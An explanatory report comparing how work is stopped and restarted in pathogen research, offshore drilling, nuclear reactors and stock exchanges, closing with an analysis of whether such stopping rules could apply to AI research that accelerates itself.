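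NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the flagged projects paused until both the board and the agency's own guidance exist. The policy gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance in one place and 180 in another, so the deadline is either mid-November 2026 or mid-January 2027. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes, showed no such guidance from NIH.

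The government still enforces the policy through funding. Universities with federal life-science funding must also report risky work funded by others. Laboratories without such funding are only encouraged to follow the policy, and the government acknowledges that it needs a new law to stop them. Purely computational work, including the design of new biological agents, is also exempt unless it involves a country or institution of concern.

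### What researchers and biosafety advocates disagree about

The researchers' main objection is that a halt also harms people. In a July 2025 letter to NIH on behalf of 40 organisations, the American Society for Microbiology (ASM) argued that the suspensions were hampering work on treatments and diagnostics and leaving the United States more vulnerable (ASM, 2025). A year later, its strategy chief, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the country should pay for better facilities and training instead of prohibiting the research.

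Biosafety advocates reply that training makes accidents rarer but no less severe. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who called the 2014 pause "really excellent news" in Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research*, estimated the risk with Alison Galvani the same year. They assumed 2 staff infections per 1,000 laboratory-years. At that rate, ten laboratories working for ten years would have about an 18% chance (1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰) of at least one infection. They cited estimates that an infection with a transmissible flu strain would have at least a 10% chance of spreading widely. The whole programme would therefore have a nearly 2% chance of causing an outbreak that spreads widely and could become a pandemic.

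Fouchier answered that his laboratory had far stronger protections than average, and calculated that his work would cause a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years. The two estimates differ by a factor of millions. Even if everyone agreed on the largest acceptable risk, they would still disagree about which experiments exceeded it. Fouchier's figure is hard to believe because it does not account for common-cause failures, such as a single careless decision. Lipsitch and Galvani's rate may be too high for the best laboratories, but it is at least based on recorded infections.

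Advocates of a halt also dispute the benefits of the research, saying that scientists can learn much of what they need from natural strains, weakened viruses or single proteins. Opponents of a halt answer that none of these can show whether a set of mutations makes a whole virus spread between animals. That seems right, but it justifies far fewer experiments than the term "gain of function" covers.

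Supporters and critics of tighter rules disagree less about the wording than they appear to. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) notes that even some supporters fear the 2026 policy will cause confusion. In a report carried by the Chinese site Huxiu, Lipsitch, one of those supporters, worries that the policy could prove too loose or too strict in practice, while the biosecurity specialist Gigi Gronvall expects it to frighten people away from infectious disease research altogether. The case for stopping flu experiments depends on how far an escaped strain could spread, and it hardly applies to tuberculosis.

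### Routine stops and unreported accidents

Lipsitch and Galvani's infection rate came from four reported infections in about 2,000 laboratory-years, so it depends on laboratories reporting their accidents.

The first of US laboratories' two main reporting duties comes from NIH's guidelines, which descend from Asilomar and still cover only recombinant or synthetic genetic material. Institutions must report significant accidents and violations within 30 days and some exposures immediately, including possible exposures at the two highest of the four biosafety levels (NIH, 2026). In August, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed extending the rules to all biohazards, including natural germs.

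The second duty comes from the select agent rules, which cover a list of especially dangerous germs and toxins, such as anthrax and Ebola virus. The rules apply regardless of who funds the work. According to the Congressional Research Service, the US has no general biosafety law with enforceable penalties, and these rules are a partial exception. A laboratory must register and must report any theft, loss or release as soon as it discovers one. Regulators can suspend its registration, which stops the work.

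Such a suspension can happen before anyone is hurt. In July 2019 the CDC halted select agent research at the Army's main infectious disease laboratory, at Fort Detrick in Maryland, partly because its system for decontaminating waste water didn't meet the standard, although there was no known leak outside the laboratory. This kind of suspension is probably biology's closest equivalent to a reactor trip, since inspectors compare equipment and procedures with written requirements. But they still have to decide whether a failure is serious enough to suspend the laboratory.

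Accident reporting is much weaker. In February 2006 a researcher at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, after cleaning a chamber used to infect mice. The university did not report the infection until April 2007, when a watchdog group was requesting the university's records. The CDC then suspended all of the university's work with select agents, and the university paid a $1 million penalty.

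National figures suggest that many other incidents went unreported. Laboratories filed 16 reports of lost or released select agents in 2004 and 269 in 2010. They are very unlikely to have become 17 times as careless in six years, so most of the increase must reflect better reporting, and laboratories must have failed to report many of the earlier incidents. It is not known how many they failed to report in later years.

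Even prominent laboratories have reported incidents late. In December 2019, a trainee at Kawaoka's laboratory in Wisconsin was working with ferrets infected with a laboratory-made H5N1 virus when the air hose came off the trainee's protective hood. According to the journalist Alison Young, the university decided that the trainee had not been exposed, ended the quarantine, and notified NIH roughly two months later. The guidelines required the university to report even a possible exposure immediately.

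## Stop-work authority in offshore drilling

Offshore drilling companies rely on workers to stop dangerous jobs before an accident happens. Under stop-work authority, anyone on a rig who thinks a job is unsafe may halt it, whatever their rank or employer, and nobody may punish them for it.

In voting logic, stop-work authority is a one-of-*n* system, which should miss very few dangers. But people, unlike sensors, influence each other and worry about their jobs. None of the 126 people on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, stopped the job that led to its blowout on 20 April 2010. The accident killed 11 people and caused the largest offshore oil spill in US history.

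### A test that failed for three hours

BP, the oil company in charge of the Macondo well, had hired the rig and its crew from Transocean. The crew had finished drilling and was sealing the well until another rig could prepare it for production. Cement at the bottom was supposed to keep oil and gas out. The weight of the drilling mud also held back the oil and gas, but the crew was about to replace much of the mud with lighter seawater.

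The pressure of a column of fluid, in pounds per square inch (psi), is

pressure = 0.052 × density × depth

with density in pounds per gallon and depth in feet. The mud weighed about 14 pounds per gallon, and the seawater weighed 8.6. Replacing the mud down to 8,367 feet would therefore take about 2,350 psi off the bottom of the well.

A negative pressure test checks whether the cement can hold without that weight. The crew lowers the pressure inside the well, releases what remains until the gauge reads zero, closes the pipe and waits. If the pressure rises again, something is leaking in. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling's *Chief Counsel’s Report* (2011) reconstructs the test from pressure records, testimony and BP's interview notes:

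| Time | What the crew did | Pressure in the drill pipe |
|---|---|---|
| 4:53 p.m. | Closed a rubber seal around the pipe | 2,325 psi, about 700 more than it should have been |
| 4:58 p.m. | Tried to release the pressure | Fell only to 260 psi, then rose to 1,262 |
| 5:26 p.m. | Tried again after tightening the seal, which had leaked | Fell to 0, then rose to 773 |
| 5:53 p.m. | Released the pressure through a second pipe, the kill line | Fell to about 0, then rose to 1,400 |
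| From 6:40 p.m. | Tested the kill line instead | Stayed at 1,400 while the kill line read 0 |

The fluid leaking past the seal could have caused the first rise in pressure, but once the crew had fixed that leak, only failed cement could explain the pressure. The final reading of 1,400 psi was roughly what the reservoir would have produced with no cement at all.

### How the crew explained the reading away

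The drilling crew and BP's two well site leaders, Robert Kaluza and Donald Vidrine, noticed that the pressure of 1,400 psi was odd. According to BP's witnesses, Jason Anderson, an experienced Transocean supervisor, attributed it to a "bladder effect", in which heavy fluid above the rubber seal pressed down on the seal and squeezed the well below. Anderson reportedly said this happened all the time. Transocean challenged these accounts, and Anderson died in the explosion. Every expert the National Commission's investigators consulted said no such effect exists. Even if it did, releasing the pressure would have removed it.

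Vidrine wanted another test, on the kill line. The line showed no pressure for 30 minutes, and the group counted that as a pass. But both pipes led to the same space, so they should have shown the same pressure. Something had probably blocked the kill line, perhaps the fluid that BP had pumped in to keep the mud and seawater apart. The fluid was 454 barrels of leftover material designed to plug cracks in rock. By using it in the well, BP could dump it at sea afterwards instead of paying to dispose of it as hazardous waste. The investigators found no evidence that anyone had tested such a mixture for this purpose.

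Vidrine kept talking about the 1,400 psi for so long that the crew found it funny. By about 8 p.m. he had accepted the test.

Several other people could have stopped the job, including the Transocean crew, who had the authority to. A BP trainee asked about the bladder effect and accepted the answer. A visiting Transocean executive had earlier noticed the drilling team's confusion and asked two senior managers to stay and help. BP engineers in Houston could see the rig's readings on their own screens. When one of them, Mark Hafle, phoned shortly before 9 p.m., Vidrine mentioned problems with the test but said the crew had resolved them.

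These people thought the well was sealed, and nothing in the commission's account suggests that any of them wanted to stop but was afraid to. They had assumed from the start that the cement was good, and they kept testing and explaining until the results seemed to confirm it. Nobody had calculated what pressures to expect. BP's instructions didn't define a pass or a failure for the test, Transocean didn't train its crews in it, and federal rules didn't require it.

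Ten people looking at the same gauge do not provide ten independent checks. If each independently had a 20% chance of objecting, the chance of at least one objection would be 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If they all defer to the most experienced person present, it drops to 20%. This is a common-cause failure, though the common cause is an explanation they all accept rather than a shared part.

Saving money was a poor reason to go ahead. The rig cost BP about $1 million a day, so three more hours of testing would have cost about $125,000. The accident eventually cost BP more than $60 billion. With hindsight, the extra testing would have been worth the money even with only a one-in-400,000 chance of preventing the accident.

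The crew then began to pump out the mud. From about 9 p.m., the readings again showed that oil and gas were entering the well, but the crew missed or misjudged the signs, partly because other work on the rig disturbed the measurements. The first explosion came at about 9:49.

### The inhibited general alarm

The rig had gas detectors that could set off a general alarm automatically. Mike Williams, its chief electronics technician, told federal investigators in July 2010 that the alarm had been "inhibited" for about a year. The detectors still sent warnings to the bridge, but someone there had to sound the alarm by hand. Williams said managers didn't want false alarms waking people at 3 a.m. Transocean replied that the setting was deliberate and followed accepted maritime practice.

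Both explanations can be true, because leaving the bridge to decide whether to sound the alarm prevents needless alarms but also delays the warning when gas is spreading. The setting did not cause the blowout, and gas reached the rig only minutes before the explosion, so an automatic alarm would have given the crew very little extra time. As with some of the blocked trips at reactors and process plants, people made the change for a good reason in everyday operation, and it mattered only in an emergency.

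### The 2010 drilling moratorium

On 27 May, five weeks after the blowout, President Obama announced an industry-wide six-month moratorium on drilling in more than 500 feet of water. Crews working on 33 exploratory wells had to stop at the first safe point, but existing wells could keep producing oil.

No preset trigger required the 2010 moratorium on deepwater drilling. The main argument for it was that other rigs might share the Deepwater Horizon's faults, especially in the blowout preventer, the stack of seabed valves that is supposed to seal a well in an emergency. Nobody yet knew why the Deepwater Horizon's had failed. The companies and government ships that would have to respond to a second spill were also busy with the first.

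Companies that served the rigs sued, and on 22 June a federal judge, Martin Feldman, blocked the moratorium. He held that the government had not adequately explained why one rig's failure meant that all deepwater drilling was dangerous. On 12 July the government issued a new order based on the type of blowout preventer instead of water depth. This criterion was better because it was closer to the suspected fault, although it covered much the same rigs.

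The government lifted the moratorium on 12 October, seven weeks early, but didn't approve the first new permit for the kind of drilling it had halted until the end of February 2011, so the stop lasted about nine months in practice. A federal review estimated that it temporarily eliminated 8,000 to 12,000 jobs. Nobody can tell whether the stop prevented another blowout, because such accidents are so rare that nine months without one would be likely anyway. A rule written before the accident, stating which rigs would stop after a major blowout and why, might have avoided the legal trouble.

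### The right to stop, and who has the last word

BOEMRE, which regulated offshore drilling after the spill, issued a safety management rule in 2010. The rule held operators accountable for ensuring that their contractors had safety policies. Stop-work authority became a federal requirement three years later, with BSEE's *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2013), a rule from BOEMRE's successor. The current text of sections 250.1930 and 250.1931, on eCFR, has not changed since. It requires the following:

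- Everyone has "the responsibility and authority, without fear of reprisal," to stop work that creates imminent risk or danger, or to decline to do it.
- Anyone told to stop must comply immediately, and the person in charge of the job must make sure that it stops in an orderly and safe way.
- One named person has ultimate work authority. Work can resume when that person decides that the danger is over, and someone must record the decision in writing.
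- Everyone must know who that person is at all times, even when several rigs or vessels are working together.

The last requirement addresses a weakness seen on the Deepwater Horizon, where command depended on whether the rig was attached to its well. The captain was in charge when the rig was moving and the installation manager when it was drilling, which caused confusion during the emergency.

The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) criticised these provisions in its *Macondo Investigation Report Volume 4* (2016). BP and Transocean already had such programmes in 2010, so the new rule requires something that had just failed. The CSB also thinks the word "imminent" is too strict, because losing one important barrier should justify a stop even while others still hold. The rule defines the term more loosely, covering any condition that "could reasonably be expected to cause" death or serious harm,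 without specifying a timeframe. But a worker deciding in a hurry is more likely to remember the word than its definition.

If a job goes wrong, a duty to stop work also lets the company blame everyone who was present and said nothing. Workers may then prefer not to look too closely at the work. Under British rules, elected safety representatives have powers, but these impose no duty on them. In Norway, a representative can halt dangerous work and isn't liable for the employer's losses.

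Management chooses the person with ultimate work authority, and the US rule gives workers who disagree no way to appeal to the regulator. Offshore workers in eastern Canada can appeal. According to *Work Refusals*, guidance from the regulator C-NLOER, a worker there can keep refusing a task until satisfied with the employer's remedy or until a government safety officer has investigated.

### Whether workers use it

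The US rule doesn't require companies to count how often workers use their stop-work authority, and good figures for offshore rigs are scarce. Most of the evidence is about why workers keep quiet.

Many offshore workers are contractors, who can easily lose their jobs. Contractors made up 118 of the 126 people on the Deepwater Horizon. In November 2012, an explosion killed three workers on a production platform owned by Black Elk Energy, where all 24 people aboard worked for contractors. The CSB notes that federal investigators found the workers hadn't stopped the job because they feared being fired. Federal rules did not yet require stop-work authority, but a written promise of it probably would not have reassured them.

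Australian Unions' *Beneath the surface* (2026) reports an early 2025 survey of offshore workers with 501 complete responses. A quarter said management pressured workers not to raise safety issues, compared with 16% in a broader survey of Australian workers two years earlier. Among those who answered a question about job security, 72% worried that raising safety issues could harm theirs, compared with 42% in the broader survey. The true gaps may be smaller, because the unions were campaigning for stronger offshore safety laws and recruited offshore workers through their own mailing lists and social media, where people with complaints are more likely to respond.

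Hierarchy may matter too. At a National Academies workshop, one speaker said workers in the Gulf of Mexico were very compliant and unlikely to question authority. Another speaker, in a National Academies discussion of worker empowerment, said workers today lack confidence, so they tend to stop and call the office. Both remarks are impressions rather than measurements. They also describe different problems, because a worker may stop when he is unsure of a reading but not when he is unsure of his standing.

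Weber, MacGregor and colleagues (2018) held ten focus groups with workers in the liquefied petroleum gas industry for their paper *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done*. They found that stopping depends on the circumstances of the job as well as on a worker's willingness. Workers hesitated if they feared how others would react, disagreed about the risk or doubted that anyone would believe them. Focus groups can't measure how often each of these reasons prevents a stop.

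The best observations come from a water utility on land. Havinga, Bancroft and Rae (2021), in *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?*, describe a three-month study in which one of them rode along with six repair crews, ten workers in all. Operators who worked alone handed over all or part of almost half their jobs, and crews stopped at least one job on over half the days observed. The usual reason was that another crew had better tools, more people or more time, and the workers didn't think of stopping as a safety decision.

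These rates don't apply to drilling rigs. Havinga and colleagues counted any job that a crew handed over or considered leaving unfinished, and most involved no serious danger. A repair crew can also leave a leaking pipe for colleagues to deal with the next day, while a drilling crew has to stay with its well. Even so, the study shows that people stop readily when stopping is ordinary and has little downside for them.

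### What makes stopping easier

At the water utility, crews didn't have to justify a handover, and they knew colleagues had stopped because of fatigue without being punished. They were more reluctant to stop if customers had no water or if no replacement crew was free. A checklist led to a stop only once, when a job turned out to be beside a railway and needed a rail observer. All but one of the crews said at least one checklist they had filled in that day contained something impossible. They didn't stop for those items because the next crew would have faced the same problem.

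Training people to speak up is popular, but Havinga and colleagues write that studies haven't found that such training as a whole improves safety. Some airline courses did make trainees more willing to challenge a superior in exercises. Written policies seem to help a little, since workers in Weber and colleagues' focus groups could point to one as their reason for stopping work. No experiment has compared rigs with different stop-work rules.

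The utility's experience suggests giving a worried rig crew someone to refer the problem to, such as an engineer on land. John Guide, who led BP's Macondo team from Houston, said later that he would have expected a call about those pressures. BP didn't require one, so calling meant admitting that the people on the rig couldn't interpret their own test. If every crew had to send in its results before continuing, calling wouldn't imply that.

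### What human judgement adds to instruments

A person can notice a danger that nobody thought to measure. *Stop work authority enforced* (2021), a safety notice from the marine contractors' association IMCA, describes a ship's master who was instructed to collect a fuel tank from an offshore platform. The landing was too small for the ship, and the ship had no suitable gear for such a heavy lift, so the master called off the job. A sensor could have stopped it only if a designer had foreseen that someone would send the wrong ship.

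The flexibility of stop-work authority also lets people argue themselves out of a correct reading. The gauge on the Deepwater Horizon was right for more than two hours while experienced people discussed why it might be wrong. An automatic stop would have acted on the reading regardless of the bladder theory. It might also have triggered at 5 p.m. because of the leaking seal, and the crew would then have had to decide whether the leak explained everything.

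Judgement therefore works best for dangers that nobody has specified, and people should have less discretion when a test result has a known meaning. BP could have set a rule in advance that any sustained rise in pressure after a release meant the test had failed, and that only the engineers in Houston could decide otherwise. Those engineers might also have believed in the bladder effect, but they would have seen the same 1,400 psi reading and judged it away from the drill floor.

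## Conditions for restarting after a stop

On an offshore rig, a stopped job resumes when one named person decides that the danger is over. A reactor's owner has to find out why it tripped before restarting it. US stock exchanges reopen after 15 minutes, regardless of why prices fell. Most halts to biological research have lasted until somebody wrote new rules.

### After a reactor trip

Before 1983, Salem's staff reviewed every trip without a formal procedure, according to NRC's *Salem Restart Status Report* (1983). They discovered the failure of 22 February only four days later, when questions from the NRC led them to reread the computer's printout of events.

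In July 1983 the NRC gave the owners of US reactors 120 days to report, under oath, how they reviewed trips. Its letter, *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events*, usually called Generic Letter 83-28, was meant to ensure that the causes of a shutdown and the response of the safety equipment were "fully understood prior to plant restart". Plants have to check both, because a trip with a harmless cause can still expose a broken safety system. At Salem, the low water level was an ordinary upset, and the real problem was that the breakers stuck.

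NRC staff then combined the best features of the owners' replies into guidelines. NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report for Generic Letter 83-28, Item 1.1* (1985), which applies them to the Susquehanna plant, gives four conditions for restarting:

- The review team knows the root cause and the sequence of events.
- The plant has dealt with the cause, at least for the near term.
- The main safety systems responded within their specified limits.
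- The review has not turned up a new safety concern, such as a cause that occurs much more often than expected.

If the plant fails any of these, a separate committee has to assess the event. Two people run the review: a manager who holds or has held a senior operator's licence, and an engineer trained to analyse such events. Either can block the restart until the committee has assessed the event.

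The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) doesn't have to approve a routine reactor restart. Under the Salem nuclear plant's new procedure, the operations manager could authorise a restart if the cause of the trip was clear and all the equipment had worked as designed. Otherwise, the plant's general manager decided after a committee had reviewed an investigation of the trip. NRC staff doubted that Salem's shift supervisors could interpret the timings on the trip printout, so the plant's owner promised to have an instrument specialist read it before every restart.

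"Fully understood" is a high standard, and Salem's own restart didn't quite meet it. NRC staff listed several likely contributors to the breaker failures, including dirt, wear and poor lubrication, and thought wear was the most probable. They accepted new trip devices because all these problems got worse with age.

Testing alone would not have justified that decision. The vendor tripped the new devices 25 times, and the plant tripped them ten more times after installing them. If a device works *n* times in a row, engineers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below

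1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 35 trips that is about 8%, which would be far too high a failure rate for a reactor's emergency shutdown. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 trips without a failure. The owner agreed to a longer bench test of 1,000 trips using the suspect type of device, but could restart the reactor before completing it. The restart therefore depended mostly on the diagnosis being right.

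### Long shutdowns under the regulator

The NRC takes over the restart decision when it has ordered the shutdown or when the reactor has exceeded a safety limit. It may also do so when the owner's performance has become very poor.

On 31 March 1987 the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania because control room operators had been inattentive on duty and managers had failed to identify and correct the problem. No instrument could have shown that this problem had been fixed. The NRC told Congress in 1988 that in such cases it decides which corrective actions a plant must complete, but it had no general criteria for deciding. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1989), a report by Congress's auditors, found the agency's actions reasonable and recommended that it write such criteria. The NRC did so in March 1990, three years after the shutdown.

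The NRC's *Oversight of Reactor Facilities in a Shutdown Condition* (2023) sets out the current procedure. A panel of NRC officials writes a restart checklist, which lists each problem with its root cause and corrective action. An outside party evaluates the plant's safety culture, and the panel assesses that evaluation. The panel then sends a written recommendation to the head of the NRC's regional office, who needs the agreement of two other senior officials to approve the restart. If the Commission ordered the shutdown, it may have to approve the restart too.

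The checklist can grow, because inspectors often find new problems in a plant that has been shut for months. The panel adds an unrelated problem only if it is serious enough, and records its reasons for leaving the others until after the restart. Without that limit, the checklist for an old plant might never be completed.

The panel normally continues its supervision for three to six months after the restart, partly because some performance indicators mean little until the reactor has run for a while.

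### After a trading halt

Traders can still place and cancel orders during a US trading halt, but the exchanges don't match them. Connault (2020), of the exchange operator IEX, examined the halt of 9 March 2020. Just before trading resumed, some buyers of QQQ, a fund that tracks large Nasdaq companies, were offering $205 while some sellers would accept $187. An exchange would normally have matched those orders immediately.

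The stock's main exchange clears this backlog with a reopening auction, in which all trades happen at one price. Roughly speaking, it chooses the price at which the most shares can change hands. Suppose investors have placed these orders (the numbers are invented):

| Price | Shares buyers want | Shares sellers offer | Shares that would trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| $98 | 900 | 200 | 200 |
| $100 | 500 | 450 | 450 |
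| $102 | 300 | 750 | 300 |

The stock reopens at $100. Exchanges announce imbalances between buyers and sellers before the auction so that traders can add orders to the smaller side. Nasdaq made its first announcement on 9 March five minutes before the halt ended, and a burst of orders arrived at the same moment.

The 15-minute halt is only a minimum for each stock. Other exchanges can't resume trading in a stock until its main exchange has reopened it. The halt on 9 March ended at 9:49:13, but the last S&P 500 stock didn't trade until 10:03:44. No S&P 500 stock took more than 15 minutes to reopen after any of that month's halts. The MWCB Working Group found that stocks reopened fastest after the 18 March halt, when shares had already been trading for hours and traders had experience from three recent halts.

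Plenty of investors took part in the auctions on the three days with early halts, when the opening and reopening auctions together were about as large as the opening auctions of January 2020. Prices were less settled on 16 March, when the halt came before most stocks had opened. More individual stocks hit their price bands and paused after that halt than after any of the others.

Since October 2020, stock index futures have been able to resume trading ten minutes into a market-wide halt, five minutes before shares can. Traders can then use the futures price as a single estimate of the whole market's value when they price hundreds of separate stocks, which they could not do in the March 2020 auctions.

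The market reopens after a trading halt without anyone having to establish why prices fell or show that the selling is over. The halt triggered by a 7% fall can happen only once a day, so the next market-wide halt comes at 13%.

It isn't clear that 15 minutes is the right length for a trading halt. Connault points out that computers don't need that long to run an auction, so the time must be for people. He saw signs that people used it, such as many orders cancelled together for no visible reason, but thought only traders could say whether it helped.

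### After a research moratorium

Recombinant DNA work resumed before anyone had shown that it was safe. For experiments that seemed more dangerous, the 1976 NIH guidelines required stricter laboratory containment and host bacteria that were less able to survive outside the laboratory.

The bird flu researchers ended their 2012 halt themselves. A February 2013 framework set the terms for projects funded by the US health department.

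NIH lifted its 2014 pause on funding gain-of-function research on 19 December 2017, in its *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017), because the health department (HHS) had adopted a way to review such work. HHS's *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research* (2017) covered research that could reasonably be expected to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. This meant a pathogen that researchers had made more transmissible or virulent, and that would probably spread uncontrollably among people and probably cause serious disease. The framework excluded natural strains, surveillance and vaccine production.

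A project had to meet eight criteria:

1. Independent experts have found the research scientifically sound.
2. The pathogen is a credible source of a future human pandemic.
3. The potential benefits to society justify the potential risks.
4. No feasible, equally effective method would be less risky.
5. The researchers and their institution can work safely and respond to accidents and security breaches.
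6. They will probably communicate the results responsibly.
7. The type of funding allows the government to oversee the work throughout.
8. The research is ethically justifiable.

The second criterion sensibly rules out the less dangerous pathogens, since making a virus more harmful does little to prepare for a pandemic if nothing like it could ever cause one. Reviewers were to recommend against funding any project that failed even one criterion. None of the criteria includes a number, so two careful reviewers could disagree on almost all of them.

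HHS lists only four projects that its panel reviewed. Two were bird flu projects that passed scientific review in 2013 and were then halted under the pause. The panel approved them with changes, and they received funding in 2019. It rejected the enhanced-pathogen work in the other two, which were referred in 2019 and 2024.

Critics thought four projects were far too few. The panel could judge only what a funding agency sent it, and the agency first had to decide that a project met the definition. If 40 projects had met it and the agency had referred only those four, the panel could have stopped at most a tenth of the projects.

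The count alone isn't enough to settle this, because the definition was so narrow that few projects may have met it. But the critics have good reason to worry, because tests on mice called into question NIH's earlier forecast about EcoHealth's hybrid coronaviruses. The panel doesn't look lax, so the weak point was probably the decision about which projects to refer to it.

### Restarting too early, or never

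A plant's staff may think they have found and fixed the cause of a failure and be wrong. After a breaker failed at Salem Unit 2 in January 1983, the owner blamed dirt and corrosion, and workers cleaned and lubricated the trip devices at both reactors. Both of Unit 1's breakers worked on 20 February but failed two days later. The NRC suspected that the January lubrication had caused some corrosion. A single success after a repair is weak evidence that the repair worked, since even a breaker that fails half the time has a 50% chance of passing one test.

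If a system restarts after a fixed time, the problem that stopped it may remain. In January 2016, China's stock market reopened after a timed halt and closed for the day within minutes. That was tolerable because the market could stop again, but stopping a laboratory a second time wouldn't bring back a virus that had escaped after the restart.

The opposite failure is a temporary stop that nobody ends. The 2014 funding pause may never have formally ended for some US agencies. Under guidance issued in January 2017, each agency could resume funding once it had its own review process. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), only HHS developed such a process, and only HHS has reported funding such research. The other agencies therefore had little reason to end the pause. If one of them funded such work without recognising or reporting it, the pause did not prevent it.

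Delay can also end a project without anyone deciding against it. The two bird flu projects received the money for their paused work about six years after scientific review. The policy meant to follow the 2025 halt came more than ten months late, and even then NIH kept the flagged projects paused. When a halt has no reliable end, researchers and officials also have a reason to interpret it narrowly. A deadline helps only if the rule states what happens when officials miss it.

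### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is unclear, because it determines what happens by default.

| Stop | Who has to show what | If nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reactor trip | The owner's staff must find and fix the cause | The reactor stays shut |
| Long shutdown under NRC oversight | The owner must satisfy the NRC | The reactor stays shut |
| US trading halt of 15 minutes | Nobody has to show anything | Trading resumes |
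| Bird flu halt of 2012 | The researchers had only to satisfy themselves, unless a funder set terms | They could resume when they chose |
| Gain-of-function funding from 2017 | The agency had to identify a project as risky, and the project then had to meet all eight criteria | A project that no one identified could get ordinary funding |
| Stopped job on an offshore rig | The person with ultimate work authority must decide that the danger is over | The job stays stopped |

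Reactor owners have to show that a restart is safe because a mistaken restart could do far more harm than a longer shutdown. Suppose waiting two more days would lose $1.9 million in electricity sales but prevent an accident that would cost $10 billion. Restarting at once then makes sense only if the chance of that accident is below about 1 in 5,000, and the owner can't be that confident without knowing what went wrong. Keeping a stock market closed, by contrast, harms everyone who needs to trade, and reopening it too early is easier to correct.

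In biology, the burden of proof can decide the dispute. Nobody can measure an engineered virus before making it, so neither researchers nor critics can prove in advance whether it will be harmless or dangerous. The US Department of Health and Human Services instead asked whether the benefits justified the risks. The outcome therefore depended on the officials who chose what to send for review and the people who then made that judgement.

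## Where the precedents stop fitting self-accelerating AI research

Nobody can prove in advance that an engineered virus is safe, and AI companies are in much the same position with a new model. Reactor owners can prove more because reactors suit automatic stops. Engineers know roughly what the fuel can withstand, and control rods usually drop faster than the danger grows. Stopping rules depend on six assumptions like these. None of the earlier fields meets all six, and AI research has trouble meeting any of them.

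| Assumption | Where it holds best | Where it was already weak | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a known limit to stay below | Reactors | Exchanges, which reset thresholds after bad days | No known limit |
| Someone independent measures the quantity directly | US exchanges | Biology laboratories that report their own accidents | Companies mostly test their own models |
| Enough past events exist to tune the threshold | US exchanges | Pandemics | No past case of runaway self-improvement |
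| The stop is faster than the danger | Reactor trips | Germany's Covid brake | Measuring can take months |
| The activity has a safe resting state | Trading halts | Aircraft on approach | Trained models and methods remain |
| One authority covers every operator | US reactors | Bird flu research | Rivals in several countries |

### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

A trigger tied to self-improvement would have to rely on evidence like METR's assessment of Anthropic, which concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main public figure, which is based on AECI, Anthropic's composite score for general capability. It reports that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier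 period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and adding other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4.

METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that the assessors were confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain it. They also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

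The acceleration in AI progress is clear only if you count models that Anthropic hasn't released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that anyone looking only at public models could still argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at its old pace. A regulator who sees only released models would learn about an acceleration late.

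Anthropic published narrower results in June. It regularly asks Claude to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

By spring, AI was much better at carrying out experiments than at deciding what to try next. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had chosen a poor next step, and asked its Claude models for an alternative. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were rated higher only about 20% of the time.

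Doubling the overall pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling the speed of researchers, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capability grows through more computing power and through better methods. If each used to contribute 1 unit of progress a year, methods have to contribute 3 units to raise the total from 2 to 4 while computing power grows as before. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so in a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, tripling the rate at which methods improve requires nine times as much labour.

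Cotra's own estimate is four to nine times, rising to perhaps ten because each new idea is harder to find than the last. Anthropic's staff informally put their speed-up at about 12 times, which fits, but such self-reports deserve little weight. In a survey by METR (2026), the typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but put the gain in the value of the work at only 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff estimated the smallest gain in value of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier research in which people had overestimated it.

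A controlled experiment would be better evidence, but METR (2026) reported in February that its own had become unreliable. More and more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who stayed probably benefited least from AI, so the measured gain was probably too small.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, uses the eightfold rise in code at Anthropic to argue that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagree. The calculation assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025.

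Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. In late November, however, The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, had called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

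Both companies' October accounts could be true, since they may use AI differently and each relies on its own capability index. But if all the labs had agreed to stop once AI doubled the pace of research, Anthropic might have been past that threshold in October while Google DeepMind was far below it. The agreement would have to specify whether all the labs must stop when one lab's measurement crosses the threshold.

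### A known limit to stay below

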